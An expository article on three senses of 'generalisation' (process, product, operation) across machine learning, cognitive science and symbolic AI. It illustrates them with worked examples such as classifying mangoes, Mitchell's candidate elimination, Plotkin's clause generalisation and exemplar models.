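# Generalisation in machine learning and cognitive science: process, product and operation

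## Three meanings of generalisation

Generalisation is the step from particular cases to something that holds beyond them. A child who has met a few dogs can tell that an animal of an unfamiliar breed is a dog, and a program that has processed a million labelled photographs correctly labels a new one. Psychologists study generalisation in people and animals. It is also the main measure of success in machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program's behaviour comes from data rather than hand-written instructions.

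Generalisation can refer to forming a general rule from cases (a *process*), to the rule that results (a *product*), or to applying the rule to a new case (an *operation*). Ordinary English allows all three. After two bad meals at a restaurant, a diner's generalisation could mean forming the belief that the food there is bad, which may take a few seconds, the belief itself, which may be false, or applying that belief to the restaurant's other branch. Forming a rule and applying it can happen separately. A customs officer applies rules that somebody else formed, and a person can form a theory about a neighbour and never use it.

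### Where the division comes from

The threefold division comes from a working group on "types of generalization" at Seminar 24192, held from 5 to 8 May 2024 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer-science seminars. The seminar brought together 30 researchers from machine learning, cognitive science and symbolic AI, which builds systems out of explicit rules and logic. *Generalization by People and Machines*, the seminar's report by Hammer, Ilievski and colleagues, lists eight members of the group, with Benjamin Paaßen of Bielefeld University as coordinator. The group's entry, which is less than a page long, distinguishes "at least three types" of generalisation: a process that constructs general concepts and rules from example data, the concepts and rules themselves, and their application to new data.

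The talks at the same seminar show why it helps to separate the meanings. Michael Biehl, who spoke on the statistical physics of learning, used "generalization" for a system's ability to apply a learned rule to data it had not met in training. Ute Schmid, speaking for cognitive science, defined it as the transfer of earlier learning to a similar new context. Luciano Serafini and Frank van Harmelen spoke for knowledge representation, the part of AI that writes knowledge down in logic, and listed ways to arrive at new classes and rules. These included subsumption, which introduces a superclass containing several existing classes, and rule mining, which starts from facts about some individuals and looks for rules that hold of a larger set. Biehl's sense roughly covers the next step, applying a rule once it has been learned.

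Twenty-five of the participants then wrote a joint paper, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2025. The preprint, *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024), keeps the working group's three senses, with two changes. It calls the third sense an "operator", and it adds that a process can extend or adapt an existing model instead of starting from examples. It also connects the three senses by explaining that the process is meant to yield a product that someone can apply to new data.

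A similar distinction had appeared earlier in neuroscience. In *How do we generalize?*, Taylor, Cortese and colleagues (2021) noticed that memory researchers used "generalization" for a kind of representation in the brain, for the transformation that produces it, or for a computation at the moment of use. These uses are close to product, process and operation. To avoid the confusion, they reserved the word for observable behaviour, regardless of the underlying mechanism.

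### Six mangoes

An example helps to tell the three senses apart. Suppose a shopper has cut open six mangoes and rated the colour and softness of each from 0 to 1. The good mangoes had (colour, softness) ratings of (0.4, 0.5), (0.5, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4), and the bad ones had ratings of (0.1, 0.2), (0.2, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.9).

Each mango is a *training example*, a case described by some features (colour and softness) together with a label (good or bad). A *learning algorithm* is a procedure that takes training examples and returns a *model*, which here means anything that assigns a label to every possible mango. Two very simple learning algorithms are enough here.

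One algorithm draws the smallest rectangle around the good mangoes, whose colours and softnesses both range from 0.4 to 0.6. The resulting rule is that a mango is good if both numbers fall within those limits, and bad otherwise. The other algorithm, nearest neighbour, keeps all six mangoes and gives any new one the label of the closest of them.

A seventh mango is at (0.65, 0.5). Its colour is 0.05 over the limit, so the rectangle rule classifies it as bad. Its distance from the good mango at (0.6, 0.4) is $\sqrt{0.05^2 + 0.1^2} \approx 0.11$, while the closest bad mango, at (0.9, 0.9), is about 0.47 away, so nearest neighbour classifies it as good.

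| | Smallest rectangle | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Find the lowest and highest colour and softness among the good mangoes | Store all six mangoes with their labels |
| Product | "Good if colour and softness are both between 0.4 and 0.6, otherwise bad" | The six stored mangoes, plus a way of measuring distance |
| Operation | Check whether the new mango lies inside the limits | Measure six distances and copy the label of the closest mango |
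| Label for (0.65, 0.5) | Bad | Good |

Both models label all six training mangoes correctly, so the shopper's records are not enough to choose between them. Their predictions for other mangoes differ because the two algorithms have different inductive biases, the machine-learning term for whatever leads an algorithm to go beyond the data in one way rather than another.

The two methods also differ in when they do most of their computation. With the rectangle, nearly all of it happens during the process, and the shopper could then forget the six mangoes and remember four numbers. With nearest neighbour, the process involves little more than storing the examples, and most of the computation happens when a new mango arrives, which is why computer scientists call such methods "lazy learning".

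Ilievski and colleagues count a set of stored examples as a product of generalisation, alongside definitions, prototypes and probability distributions. Someone who thinks a generalisation must be general could fairly object that the six mangoes stored by nearest neighbour are particular. Their choice is still defensible if the product also includes the distance measure, because the two together determine a label for every point in the square (ties aside). The rectangle does the same, although with nearest neighbour nobody draws the boundary.

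Psychologists have argued over the same contrast in people. Wu, Meder and Schulz (2024), in *Unifying Principles of Generalization*, illustrate it with sandwiches, charted by how flat they are and how far the bread encloses the filling. A rule-based learner draws a rectangle around the known sandwiches, while a similarity-based learner compares a new item, such as a hot dog, with the ones in memory. Taylor and colleagues began collaborating to settle a related dispute over whether the brain merges experiences into a summary or keeps them separate and combines them on demand. They eventually agreed that both probably happen. It is often hard to tell from behaviour alone which method someone is using. A shopper who calls the seventh mango good might be comparing it with one remembered mango, or might have a rule with wider limits than 0.4 and 0.6.

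### Distributions, neural networks and language models

The shopper cares about mangoes she has not bought yet. To say anything exact about those, statisticians assume a *probability distribution*, which specifies how often each combination of colour, softness and quality turns up. The distribution that the training examples come from is called the *training distribution*. Statisticians usually also assume that all cases, old and new, are *independent and identically distributed* (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn separately from the same distribution. Real mangoes can break this assumption. If the shopper took all six from one branch, the draws were not independent, and if she switches to another orchard, the distribution may change.

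With a distribution in place, the quality of a model becomes a number. Its *risk* is the error it can expect on a fresh case. For a model $h$ that sorts things into classes, with each mistake counting as one error, that is

$$R(h) = P_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\,h(x) \neq y\,],$$

the probability that the model's label $h(x)$ differs from the true label $y$ when the case $x$ and its label come from the distribution $D$. Training error is the share of mistakes on the training examples, and it can be far lower. Suppose that mangoes occur evenly over the whole square of colours and softnesses, and that the truly good ones are all those with both values between 0.3 and 0.7. They take up 0.16 of the square. The shopper's rectangle covers only 0.04 of it, all of that truly good, and so mislabels the remaining 0.12. Its training error is zero and its risk is 12 per cent. The shopper cannot work out that second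 figure herself, because she does not know $D$; she can only estimate it by trying the rule on mangoes that played no part in forming it.

Most current AI systems use neural networks rather than rectangles or stored cases alone. A *neural network* is a model made of many simple connected units, and its behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights little by little to reduce the error on the training examples. *Future of AI*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, describes the large networks of deep learning as big parametric curves fitted to data. A network for mangoes, for example, would be a formula that turns colour and softness into a score, with weights that set the shape of the line between good and bad. Here the process is training, the product is the network with its final weights, and the operation is running it on a new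 input.

A *language model* is usually a neural network too. Its training examples are stretches of text, and the label for each is the token (a word or piece of a word) that came next. Developers commonly then train the model further on instructions or on people's ratings of its answers. The product is harder to identify than with the rectangle, since nobody can read a rule off billions of weights as one can read off "between 0.4 and 0.6". Ilievski and colleagues use the word in all three senses in one sentence, writing that model builders assume that language models have generalised (process) to generalisations (product) that allow generalisation (operator) to entirely new tasks. These are separate assumptions and need separate evidence. For instance, a correct answer to a new question is evidence about the operation, and only indirectly about what the weights contain.

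### What published definitions pick out

Current definitions of generalisation refer to different things, and the word "process" causes much of the confusion.

Some definitions describe generalisation as forming something general. The forum post *Two Definitions of Generalization* quotes Wikipedia's definition, in which a generalisation is a form of abstraction that turns the common properties of instances into "general concepts or claims". By that definition, the shopper generalised when she drew her rectangle, before the seventh mango arrived.

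Most recent definitions from psychology describe generalisation as the use of existing knowledge in new cases. Wu and colleagues define it as "the process of applying previously acquired knowledge to new, unfamiliar situations". For Thalmann and Schulz (2025), it is "the use of previously acquired knowledge when responding to previously unobserved objects". The paper *An attempt to replicate action-effect learning and its generalization without stimulus-stimulus learning* cites the American Psychological Association for a similar definition, the "cognitive process" that lets people apply knowledge from one context in another like it. By all three definitions, the shopper generalises when she judges the seventh mango. Two of them contain the word "process", which here means what the Dagstuhl group lists as application.

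The definition that Ilievski and colleagues present as typical is also mainly about use. It describes a process of "transferring knowledge or skills from specific instances or exemplars to new contexts", and they credit it to *Simplicity and generalization* (Son, Smith and Goldstone, 2008). That wording does not appear in the 2008 paper. The closest phrase is the paper's opening one, "the adaptive application of past experience to new circumstances", which has the same emphasis. It is a little odd that Ilievski and colleagues open with a definition about use and then define the process sense as the construction of concepts and rules. Even their account of that sense includes some application, because one of the three kinds of process they take from the cognitive scientist Robert French is the "application or extension" of a schema to various situations.

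An experiment by Son and colleagues shows how psychologists often divide the vocabulary. They taught 32 toddlers, about 17 months old on average, the names of unfamiliar toys. Half the children saw intricately painted toys and half saw plain versions built from two to four geometric shapes. Each child then had to pick the named toy from a pair, and after that to pick a toy of the same shape in a different colour. Both groups remembered the original toys about equally well, with 67 per cent correct for the intricate toys and 69 per cent for the plain ones. On the recoloured toys, the children who had seen plain versions scored 68 per cent, while the others scored 44 per cent, no better than guessing. Son and colleagues call the child's choice at the test "generalization", and the earlier work of finding what matters about a toy's shape "abstraction". A psychologist and a logician can therefore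 agree about everything that happens in such an experiment and still disagree about which part to call generalisation.

Statistical learning theory, the mathematics behind much of machine learning, also deals with application, but focuses on how well it works. Ilievski and colleagues place a model's ability to make accurate predictions on new data at the core of the theory. Generalisation in this sense is a matter of degree, and is a property of a model relative to a distribution. The same rectangle could have a risk of 12 per cent in one orchard and 40 per cent in another.

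This adds success, which the psychologists' definitions mostly leave out. Suppose the seventh mango is bad inside. A shopper who used nearest neighbour and called it good has still applied earlier knowledge to an unobserved object, so she has generalised by Thalmann and Schulz's definition. An engineer would be more likely to say that the shopper's model failed to generalise. Thalmann and Schulz come closer to the engineer's usage when they describe "systematic failures of generalization", since one of their examples is people who rely too heavily on simple rules when they sort new objects. By their own definition, those people are still generalising, even though they do it badly.

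From here on, *process* means forming a general concept, rule or model from cases or from an earlier model. *Product* means the concept, rule or model formed, including a set of stored cases with a way of comparing new ones to it. *Operation* means applying a product to a new case, whether or not the answer is right. "Operation" is a better word for this than "operator" because an operator in mathematics is a kind of function, so the shopper's rule would be both the product and the operator. Wu and colleagues and the American Psychological Association use "process" for what is here called the *operation*.

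## Generalisation as a process: forming a general rule from particular cases

When the shopper drew a rectangle around her good mangoes, she formed a general rule from particular cases. Ilievski and colleagues say that cognitive scientists usually call this abstraction, but their own account of the process is wider, and parts of it hardly involve examples.

### French's three kinds

Ilievski and colleagues take three kinds of process from Robert French's 1995 work. *Abstraction* turns concrete cases into a schema, a general pattern with the details left open. *Extension* applies or stretches an existing schema to cover further situations. *Analogy* adapts a schema to a different context.

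Research on mathematics teaching has good examples of all three in people. Ellis, Tillema and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization Across Domains*, describe a middle-school student, Willow, studying a drawing of a growing rectangle. When its length was 4 cm, its area was 6 cm². Willow first decided, wrongly, that the area is always 2 more than the length. Then she pictured the rectangle growing from nothing, and realised that every 4 cm added to the length would add 6 cm² to the area. She ended with the formula A = 1.5 × L, abstracted from the particular lengths and areas she had considered.

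Examples of the other two kinds come from *The Processes and Products of Students' Generalizing Activity*, which reports Tillema and Gatza's interviews with high-school students about counting problems. Trevon could count the sandwiches possible with four breads and six meats by pairing every bread with every meat. The interviewer then asked how many three-card hands are possible if one person holds three hearts, another three diamonds and a third three spades, and each hand takes one card from each person. Trevon said 18. When he tried to lay the hands out, he lost track of them, so he first paired each heart with each diamond, then paired each of those nine pairs with each spade, which gives 27. He had extended his method for combining two sets of items to three sets.

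Shante gave the right answer, 27, almost at once, but could not explain it. She was unsure what counted as a valid hand, because cards are all the same sort of object, unlike bread and cheese. She resolved this by analogy with a sandwich problem she had already solved, treating the spades as meats, the diamonds as cheeses and the hearts as breads.

These labels could arguably be swapped. Trevon changed his method to suit the new problem, which sounds like adaptation, while Shante kept hers and worked out how it applied. There is probably no sharp boundary between extension and analogy.

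Ilievski and colleagues also match each kind to methods in machine learning. Abstraction covers any program that learns a concept from labelled cases. Extension corresponds to methods such as continual learning, in which a program that can already recognise ten kinds of fruit learns an eleventh. In a neural network, training on the new fruit can alter weights that the other ten depended on, a failure known as catastrophic forgetting. Analogy corresponds to transfer learning, in which engineers take, for example, a network trained on everyday photographs and retrain it on X-rays. The mathematical theory of learning deals mostly with abstraction and is much less developed for extension and analogy.

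### More general and less general rules

Abstraction is the easiest of the three to write out as an exact procedure. To do so, one first has to define what makes one rule more general than another. Tom Mitchell's textbook chapter *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering* does this with a small example, in which a program has to learn on which days a man called Aldo enjoys his favourite water sport. It has records of four days:

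| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | Sunny | Sunny | Rainy | Sunny |
| Air | Warm | Warm | Cold | Warm |
| Humidity | Normal | High | High | High |
| Wind | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Water | Warm | Warm | Warm | Cool |
| Forecast | Same | Same | Change | Change |
| Enjoys sport | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

A rule gives either a required value or a question mark, meaning "anything", for each of the six attributes in order. The rule (Sunny, ?, ?, Strong, ?, ?) covers all sunny days with a strong wind. One rule is at least as general as another if it covers every case that the other covers. In symbols, where $X$ is the set of possible days and $h(x)=1$ means that rule $h$ covers day $x$,

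$$h_j \geq_g h_k \quad\text{if and only if}\quad h_k(x)=1 \Rightarrow h_j(x)=1 \ \text{ for every } x \in X.$$

So (Sunny, ?, ?, ?, ?, ?) is more general than (Sunny, ?, ?, Strong, ?, ?). The rules for sunny days with strong wind and sunny days with cool water can't be ranked this way, because each covers days that the other leaves out. Mathematicians call an ordering that leaves some pairs unranked *partial*. The ordering doesn't depend on whether the rules are true, so a false rule can be more general than a true one. In the mango example, a rectangle is more general than any smaller rectangle inside it.

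With three kinds of sky and two values for every other attribute, there are 96 possible days, and so $2^{96}$ (about $8 \times 10^{28}$) different sets of days that Aldo might enjoy. The rule format can express only 973 of these sets. It cannot express "sunny or cloudy", for instance. This restriction is a strong inductive bias, and it is why four days of records can narrow down the possible rules as much as they do.

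### Search between two boundaries

In *Generalization as Search* (1982), Mitchell treated generalisation as a search through all the rules that a format can express. The space of rules is usually vast, and Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli later wrote that the central problem is using data, assumptions and knowledge to constrain the search.

Mitchell's candidate elimination algorithm keeps track of two boundaries instead of listing the rules one by one. S contains the most specific rules that agree with every example so far, and G contains the most general ones. Any rule between the two boundaries also agrees with all the examples.

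- After a positive example, the algorithm makes S just general enough to cover it, and deletes any rule in G that fails to cover it.
- After a negative example, it makes the rules in G just specific enough to exclude it, and deletes any rule in S that covers it. Each new rule in G must still be at least as general as some rule in S.

At the start, S covers no day and G covers every day. The four records then change them as follows.

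| After | S | G |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 (yes) | (Sunny, Warm, Normal, Strong, Warm, Same) | (?, ?, ?, ?, ?, ?) |
| Day 2 (yes) | (Sunny, Warm, ?, Strong, Warm, Same) | (?, ?, ?, ?, ?, ?) |
| Day 3 (no) | (Sunny, Warm, ?, Strong, Warm, Same) | (Sunny, ?, ?, ?, ?, ?), (?, Warm, ?, ?, ?, ?), (?, ?, ?, ?, ?, Same) |
| Day 4 (yes) | (Sunny, Warm, ?, Strong, ?, ?) | (Sunny, ?, ?, ?, ?, ?), (?, Warm, ?, ?, ?, ?) |

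Day 2 differs from day 1 only in humidity, so the algorithm drops the condition on humidity. On day 3 it has to add a condition to G. Requiring normal humidity would exclude day 3, but it would also exclude day 2, which Aldo enjoyed, so the algorithm rejects that condition, leaving three alternatives. Day 4 then rules out the one about the forecast, because Aldo enjoyed that day even though the forecast was for a change.

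Six rules are left: the one in S, the two in G, and three in between. They all predict that Aldo will enjoy any sunny, warm day with a strong wind, and that he will not enjoy a cold, rainy one. For a sunny, warm day with a light wind, three rules predict that he will enjoy it and three predict that he will not. The process has therefore not arrived at a single rule, but it has identified the days on which the remaining rules disagree.

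The shopper's rectangle algorithm tracked only S and did not use the bad mangoes. Mitchell's chapter applies the same method, called Find-S, to the Aldo example. Mitchell asks why anyone should prefer the most specific rule to the most general one, or to one in between, and the data alone give no reason to do so.

Both algorithms cope badly with errors in the data. If someone had mistakenly recorded day 2 as a "no", no rule in this format would fit the records, because any rule that covers days 1 and 4 also covers day 2. Candidate elimination would then end with no rules. This sensitivity to errors has limited its practical use, but the underlying idea spread widely. De Raedt and Bruynooghe based a generic algorithm, Gencol, on Mitchell's paper, leaving the search strategy and the description language open. They conjectured that most concept-learning algorithms that work by generalising and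 specialising are special cases of Gencol.

### Generalising two clauses

Relations between things, such as being somebody's grandparent, are hard to describe with a list of attributes and easier to describe in logic. In 1970 Gordon Plotkin showed how to compute the *least general generalisation* of two logical clauses, which is the most specific clause that is at least as general as both. The method keeps whatever the clauses share and replaces each pair of differing terms with a variable, using the same variable wherever the same pair recurs.

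Take two short clauses about two families, with the arrow meaning "if":

```
grandparent(ann, carl)  ←  parent(ann, bob),  parent(bob, carl)
grandparent(dora, fred) ←  parent(dora, eve), parent(eve, fred)
```

In the conclusions, Ann and Dora appear as the first argument, and Carl and Fred as the second. Replacing the first pair with X and the second with Y gives grandparent(X, Y).

The method then compares each condition of one clause with each condition of the other, which makes four comparisons. Comparing parent(ann, bob) with parent(dora, eve) gives parent(X, Z), where Z is a new variable for Bob and Eve. Comparing parent(bob, carl) with parent(eve, fred) gives parent(Z, Y). The two remaining comparisons cross over, matching Ann's condition with Eve's and Bob's with Dora's. They bring in variables that appear nowhere else, so they require only that somebody is the parent of somebody.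 The other conditions already guarantee that, and dropping these two changes nothing. What remains is the usual definition of a grandparent:

```
grandparent(X, Y) ← parent(X, Z), parent(Z, Y)
```

Without the rule about reusing variables, the clause would have lost the link through Z and implied that anyone with a child is a grandparent of anyone with a parent.

Clauses need a new definition of "more general". In Plotkin's method, one clause is at least as general as another if some substitution for its variables turns all its parts into parts of the other. Substituting Ann, Carl and Bob for X, Y and Z recovers the clause about Ann's family. Logicians call this relation *subsumption*. Zdravko Markov lists two other orderings that researchers use in inductive logic programming, the study of how to learn logical rules from examples. One is logical implication, and the other is implication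 with the help of background knowledge. Background knowledge makes an ordering more powerful, but two clauses may then have no least generalisation.

### Two uses of "operator"

Researchers in symbolic AI call rewriting steps like these, such as turning Ann into X, *generalisation operators*. *Generalization operators* describes another, the drop-condition operator of the rule-learning program YAILS, which deletes one condition from a rule. Deleting the condition on water from (Sunny, Warm, ?, Strong, Warm, Same) gives a rule that covers more days. It may also cover more days wrongly, so YAILS uses measures of both coverage and error to guide its search.

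*Inferential Theory of Learning as a Conceptual Basis for Multistrategy Learning* (Michalski, 1993) makes such steps the basis of a general theory. It describes learning as a search through a space of possible knowledge, in which the learner applies operators to move from one piece of knowledge to another. These operators include generalisation and its opposite, specialisation.

An operator in this sense takes a rule and returns a different rule, so it belongs to the process. Ilievski and colleagues use "operator" for the operation, which takes a new case, such as tomorrow's weather, and returns a prediction. Readers of both literatures could easily confuse the two.

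### Other processes in symbolic AI

Serafini and van Harmelen's list of processes, in the Dagstuhl report by Hammer and colleagues, also includes several that look less like Mitchell's search. Each works within a logical language and a background theory that states the learner's assumptions.

*Predicate invention* picks out a set of individuals and gives necessary and sufficient conditions for belonging to it. For example, a program could define "only child" from records of who is whose parent, even if that concept does not appear in the records. *Clustering* divides individuals into groups by the similarity of their properties and adds a new symbol for each group. A shopper who had not tasted any mangoes could still sort them into soft yellow ones and hard green ones.

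They also include the *extension of a formal theory*. Here someone adds new symbols and axioms to an old theory $T$ to get a wider one, $T'$, and identifies a condition $C$ under which the two agree:

$$T \models \varphi \quad\text{if and only if}\quad C,\, T' \models \varphi,$$

where $\models$ means "has as a logical consequence". For instance, let $T$ be the rule that water boils at 100 °C. A wider theory adds air pressure and relates the boiling point to it. If $C$ fixes the pressure at one atmosphere, the wider theory gives back the old rule. The old theory has become a special case of the new one.

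### Structure mapping

Serafini and van Harmelen also list building analogies. They define an analogy as a mapping from the objects of a base domain to those of a target domain that preserves the relations between objects. Many mappings can meet that condition, and Dedre Gentner's structure-mapping theory (1983) explains which ones people prefer. Her best-known example, simplified below, compares the solar system with an atom.

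1. Describe both domains. The sun is hot and yellow. It is more massive than a planet and attracts it, and these two facts together cause the planet to revolve around the sun. The learner knows only that an atom's nucleus is more massive than an electron and attracts it.
2. Match relations and ignore the properties of single objects. That the sun is yellow plays no part. "The sun attracts the planet" matches "the nucleus attracts the electron", which pairs the sun with the nucleus and the planet with the electron.
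3. Keep only consistent matches. Each object may have one partner at most. The relation "more massive than" suggests the same two pairs, so it fits.
4. Prefer connected relations. If several mappings are possible, choose the one that preserves a system of relations tied together by something like causation, over one that preserves the same number of isolated facts. Gentner called this preference *systematicity*.
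5. Carry over what is missing. The planet's revolution belongs to the matched system but has no counterpart in the atom, so the learner infers that the electron revolves around the nucleus, and for the same reason.

The conclusion is a guess, and in this case physicists have since rejected it, because electrons do not follow orbits as planets do.

So far the learner has a new idea about atoms, but nothing that covers both atoms and solar systems. Kenneth Forbus, who has built computer models of Gentner's theory, argued at Dagstuhl that matching can also provide such a generalisation, since it identifies what a set of examples has in common. Here, the common part is that a heavy body attracts a light one, which revolves around it. Plotkin's method would produce something close to this from the same two descriptions, but it compares everything with everything, while structure mapping allows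 each object one partner. In the grandparent example, structure mapping would never have matched Ann with both Dora and Eve, so the two useless conditions would not have appeared. Forbus also discussed the hypothesis that people's knowledge starts out concrete and becomes abstract in stages, and only in part.

### Fitting weights

Neural networks have no conditions to drop and no constants to replace. Their training usually follows some version of *gradient descent*:

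$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\, \nabla L(w).$$

Here $w$ stands for the weights, $L(w)$ is the error on the training examples, $\nabla L(w)$ is the direction in which the error grows fastest, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step.

Aldo's four days are enough to try this with a single unit, the simplest possible network. A sunny sky, warm air, high humidity, strong wind, warm water and an unchanged forecast each score +1, and their alternatives in the records score −1. The unit multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. A positive total predicts that Aldo will enjoy the day. The target is +1 for yes and −1 for no, and all weights start at zero. With half the squared error as $L$ and a step size of 0.1, each day changes every weight by 0.1 × (target − total) × score.

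| Weights after | Sky | Air | Humidity | Wind | Water | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Day 2 | 0.16 | 0.16 | −0.04 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Day 3 | 0.24 | 0.24 | −0.12 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Day 4 | 0.33 | 0.33 | −0.03 | 0.17 | −0.01 | 0.15 |

After one pass the unit classifies all four days correctly. Sky and air, the two attributes in G at the end of Mitchell's procedure, have the largest weights. Humidity and water, on which S no longer has a condition, have weights near zero. Humidity's weight went up and down and happened to finish close to zero, so no single step removed it from consideration. Michalski wrote of neural networks in general that the separate weight changes may match no rule of inference, but together they can have "a global effect equivalent to generalizing a set of examples".

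A large practical advantage of fitting weights is that one wrong record pushes the weights slightly in the wrong direction instead of halting the whole procedure. But the learner no longer has an exact record of which rules are still consistent with the data. The final weights also depend on the order of the days and the size of the steps, whereas candidate elimination reaches the same boundaries in any order.

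### Ellis's study of students

Amy Ellis separated process from product in mathematics education in 2007, seventeen years before the Dagstuhl seminar. She based her taxonomy on observations of seven seventh-grade students learning about ratios and linear functions. *Generalization Across Multiple Mathematical Domains* (Ellis, Lockwood and colleagues, 2021) describes her *generalising actions* as mental actions that an observer infers from what a student does, and her *reflection generalisations* as the final statements that the student shares. The three types of generalising action are *relating* one problem or object to another, *searching* for a pattern or some other similarity, and *extending* a rule to new cases.

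The later study, with 93 participants from middle school to college, replaced "searching" with a broader category called "forming". It also used "generalizing" for the activity and "generalization" for its outcome. Ellis arrived at this distinction by observing learners and the Dagstuhl group by comparing disciplines, so their agreement is some evidence that the distinction between process and product is a natural one. Tillema and Gatza add a practical reason to make it. Students can generalise without ever making a general statement, so a researcher who collected only statements would miss those students.

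Operation has less support as a separate third sense. When the interviewer asked Willow what would happen if the rectangle grew by another 4 cm, she used her mistaken first rule and answered that the area could be 10. In this report's terms that is an operation, because she applied an existing rule to a new case. Ellis and her co-workers call it extending and count it as part of generalising, much as in French's list.

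This may be more than loose terminology, because people often change a rule while using it. Trevon set out to apply his method for sandwiches and ended up improving it. In a learner like him, process and operation can be parts of one event. They are much easier to separate in a program whose weights stay fixed after training.

### Testing the definition

The process of generalisation need not start from examples. The theory of boiling points, for example, started from an older theory. Michalski wanted learning systems to accept any kind of knowledge as input, including earlier generalisations and mathematical equations.

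*Explanation-based generalisation*, a method that Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli helped to develop, is a mixed case in which the learner uses one example together with a theory that explains it. Someone who sees a red box resting safely on a table, and knows that the table holds because the box weighs less than 20 kg, can conclude that any box below that weight will be safe there, whatever its colour. Michalski classes this as deduction, so a process of generalisation does not have to go beyond what the learner already knows. The learner does need some input, though, and has to do something with it. A child who hears that all spiders have eight legs, and simply remembers the sentence, has acquired the product of somebody else's process of generalisation.

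Whether the result must be more abstract than the input depends on the meaning of "abstract". According to *A Taxonomic Analysis of Abstraction*, an idea can be abstract because it has no material referent (as with justice), because it includes only some of a thing's attributes, or because it applies to many instances. The first sense does not work as a requirement, since rules about mangoes are not abstract in that way.

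Generalisation does not require leaving out attributes either. Nearest neighbour, for example, keeps all the information about the six mangoes. Michalski distinguishes generalisation, which enlarges the set of things a description is about, from abstraction, which reduces the detail of the description. Going from "these six mangoes are sweet" to "all mangoes from this farm are sweet" is generalisation with no loss of detail. Replacing "this mango weighs 312 grams" with "this mango is medium-sized" is abstraction, because the description loses detail but is still about one mango.

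The remaining condition, that the result applies to many instances, seems necessary. A process whose result held only for the cases it started from would just record those cases. But the result does not have to apply to more instances than the input did. A network retrained on X-rays need not be more general than the one trained on photographs, and a model of the atom is not more general than the model of the solar system it was based on. In candidate elimination, G starts with a rule that covers every day and becomes more specific. The definition must therefore require a general result, but not one more general than what the process began with.

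## Generalisation as a product: the concept, rule or model that results

The result of generalisation can take many forms. Besides stored examples, definitions, prototypes and probability distributions, Ilievski and colleagues list attributes with upper and lower bounds, functions and graphs. These forms differ in what a learner has to store and in how it judges a new case.

### Five descriptions of a good mango

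The shopper's six mangoes can be turned into any of five products.

- An *explicit rule* gives a condition for membership. The shopper's rule is that colour and softness both lie between 0.4 and 0.6.
- A *prototype* is a category's typical member, often an average. The good mangoes average (0.5, 0.5) and the bad ones about (0.40, 0.67).
- *Exemplars* are individual members that the learner keeps, as nearest neighbour does.
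- A *probability distribution* describes how common each kind of mango is within a category. A simple version keeps the average and spread of each feature and assumes a bell curve. The good mangoes have a spread (standard deviation) of 0.1 in both features, and the bad ones have 0.44 in colour and 0.40 in softness.
- A *fitted function* is a formula with numbers that a program adjusts to the data. One that suits these mangoes is 0.1 − (colour − 0.5)² − (softness − 0.5)², where a positive result means "good".

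| Form | What the learner keeps | The seventh mango, at (0.65, 0.5) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit rule | Four limits | Its colour is above 0.6 | Bad |
| Prototype | Two averages | It is 0.15 from the good average and 0.30 from the bad one | Good |
| Exemplars | Six labelled mangoes | It is 0.11 from the nearest good mango and 0.47 from the nearest bad one | Good |
| Distribution | Averages and spreads | The curve for good mangoes is about seven times as high there | Good |
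| Function | Three numbers and the shape of the formula | The result is 0.0775 | Good |

Four of the five products label all six training mangoes correctly. The prototypes mislabel the bad mango at (0.1, 0.2) as good, because it is 0.50 from the good average and 0.55 from the bad one. Bad mangoes can be underripe or overripe, and the average of the two is a fairly ordinary mango. The distribution avoids this mistake because it also records how widely the bad mangoes vary. A program can also sample imaginary new mangoes from the distribution, and Ilievski and colleagues note that generative AI models implicitly rely on this kind of product.

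Psychologists' exemplar models usually compare a new case with every stored case, instead of only the nearest. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Prototype or Exemplar Representations in the 5/5 Category Learning Task*, set out the best-known one, the generalised context model:

$$d_{ij} = c\sum_k w_k\,|x_{ik}-x_{jk}|, \qquad s_{ij} = e^{-d_{ij}}, \qquad P(\text{good}\mid i) = \frac{\sum_{j \in \text{good}} s_{ij}}{\sum_{j \in \text{good}} s_{ij} + \sum_{j \in \text{bad}} s_{ij}}.$$

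Here $x_{ik}$ is the value of feature $k$ for the new case $i$, and $j$ is a stored case. The attention weights $w_k$ add up to 1 and determine how much each feature matters. The number $c$ determines how fast similarity $s$ falls with distance $d$. If colour and softness get equal weight and $c$ is 10, the model classifies the seventh mango as good with a probability of 94 per cent.

### Rules and similarity in people

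Psychologists have long argued about which of these products people form. Wu and colleagues distinguish rules from similarity, and count both prototypes and exemplars as similarity. Rules are quick to apply, and people can combine them into endless new ones, but having so many candidates makes rules hard to learn. Rules can also be too rigid. A rule that defines a sandwich as food flattened between two pieces of bread excludes open sandwiches. Similarity handles such borderline cases more easily, but critics since the philosopher Nelson Goodman have objected that any two things are similar in endlessly many ways.

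An experiment by Allen and Brooks (1991) shows how hard it is for people to use a rule alone. *Exemplar effects in the context of a categorization rule* describes the experiment, in which participants had a rule for sorting imaginary animals. An animal with at least two of three features (six legs, an angular body and spots) was a Builder, and any other was a Digger. The rule covered every case, so participants didn't need to remember earlier animals. Even so, their answers about new animals depended partly on how similar those animals were to the ones in training.

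Behaviour that looks like rule-following can come from stored cases. Nosofsky and Johansen cite several studies in which an exemplar model, which stores individual cases, accounted very well for results that seemed to show people abstracting rules. In *Generalizations by Rule Models and Exemplar Models of Category Learning*, Palmeri and Nosofsky compared an exemplar model with one that learns rules and their exceptions. Both predicted people's average answers to new items extremely well, so averages are poor evidence for deciding whether people use rules or exemplars.

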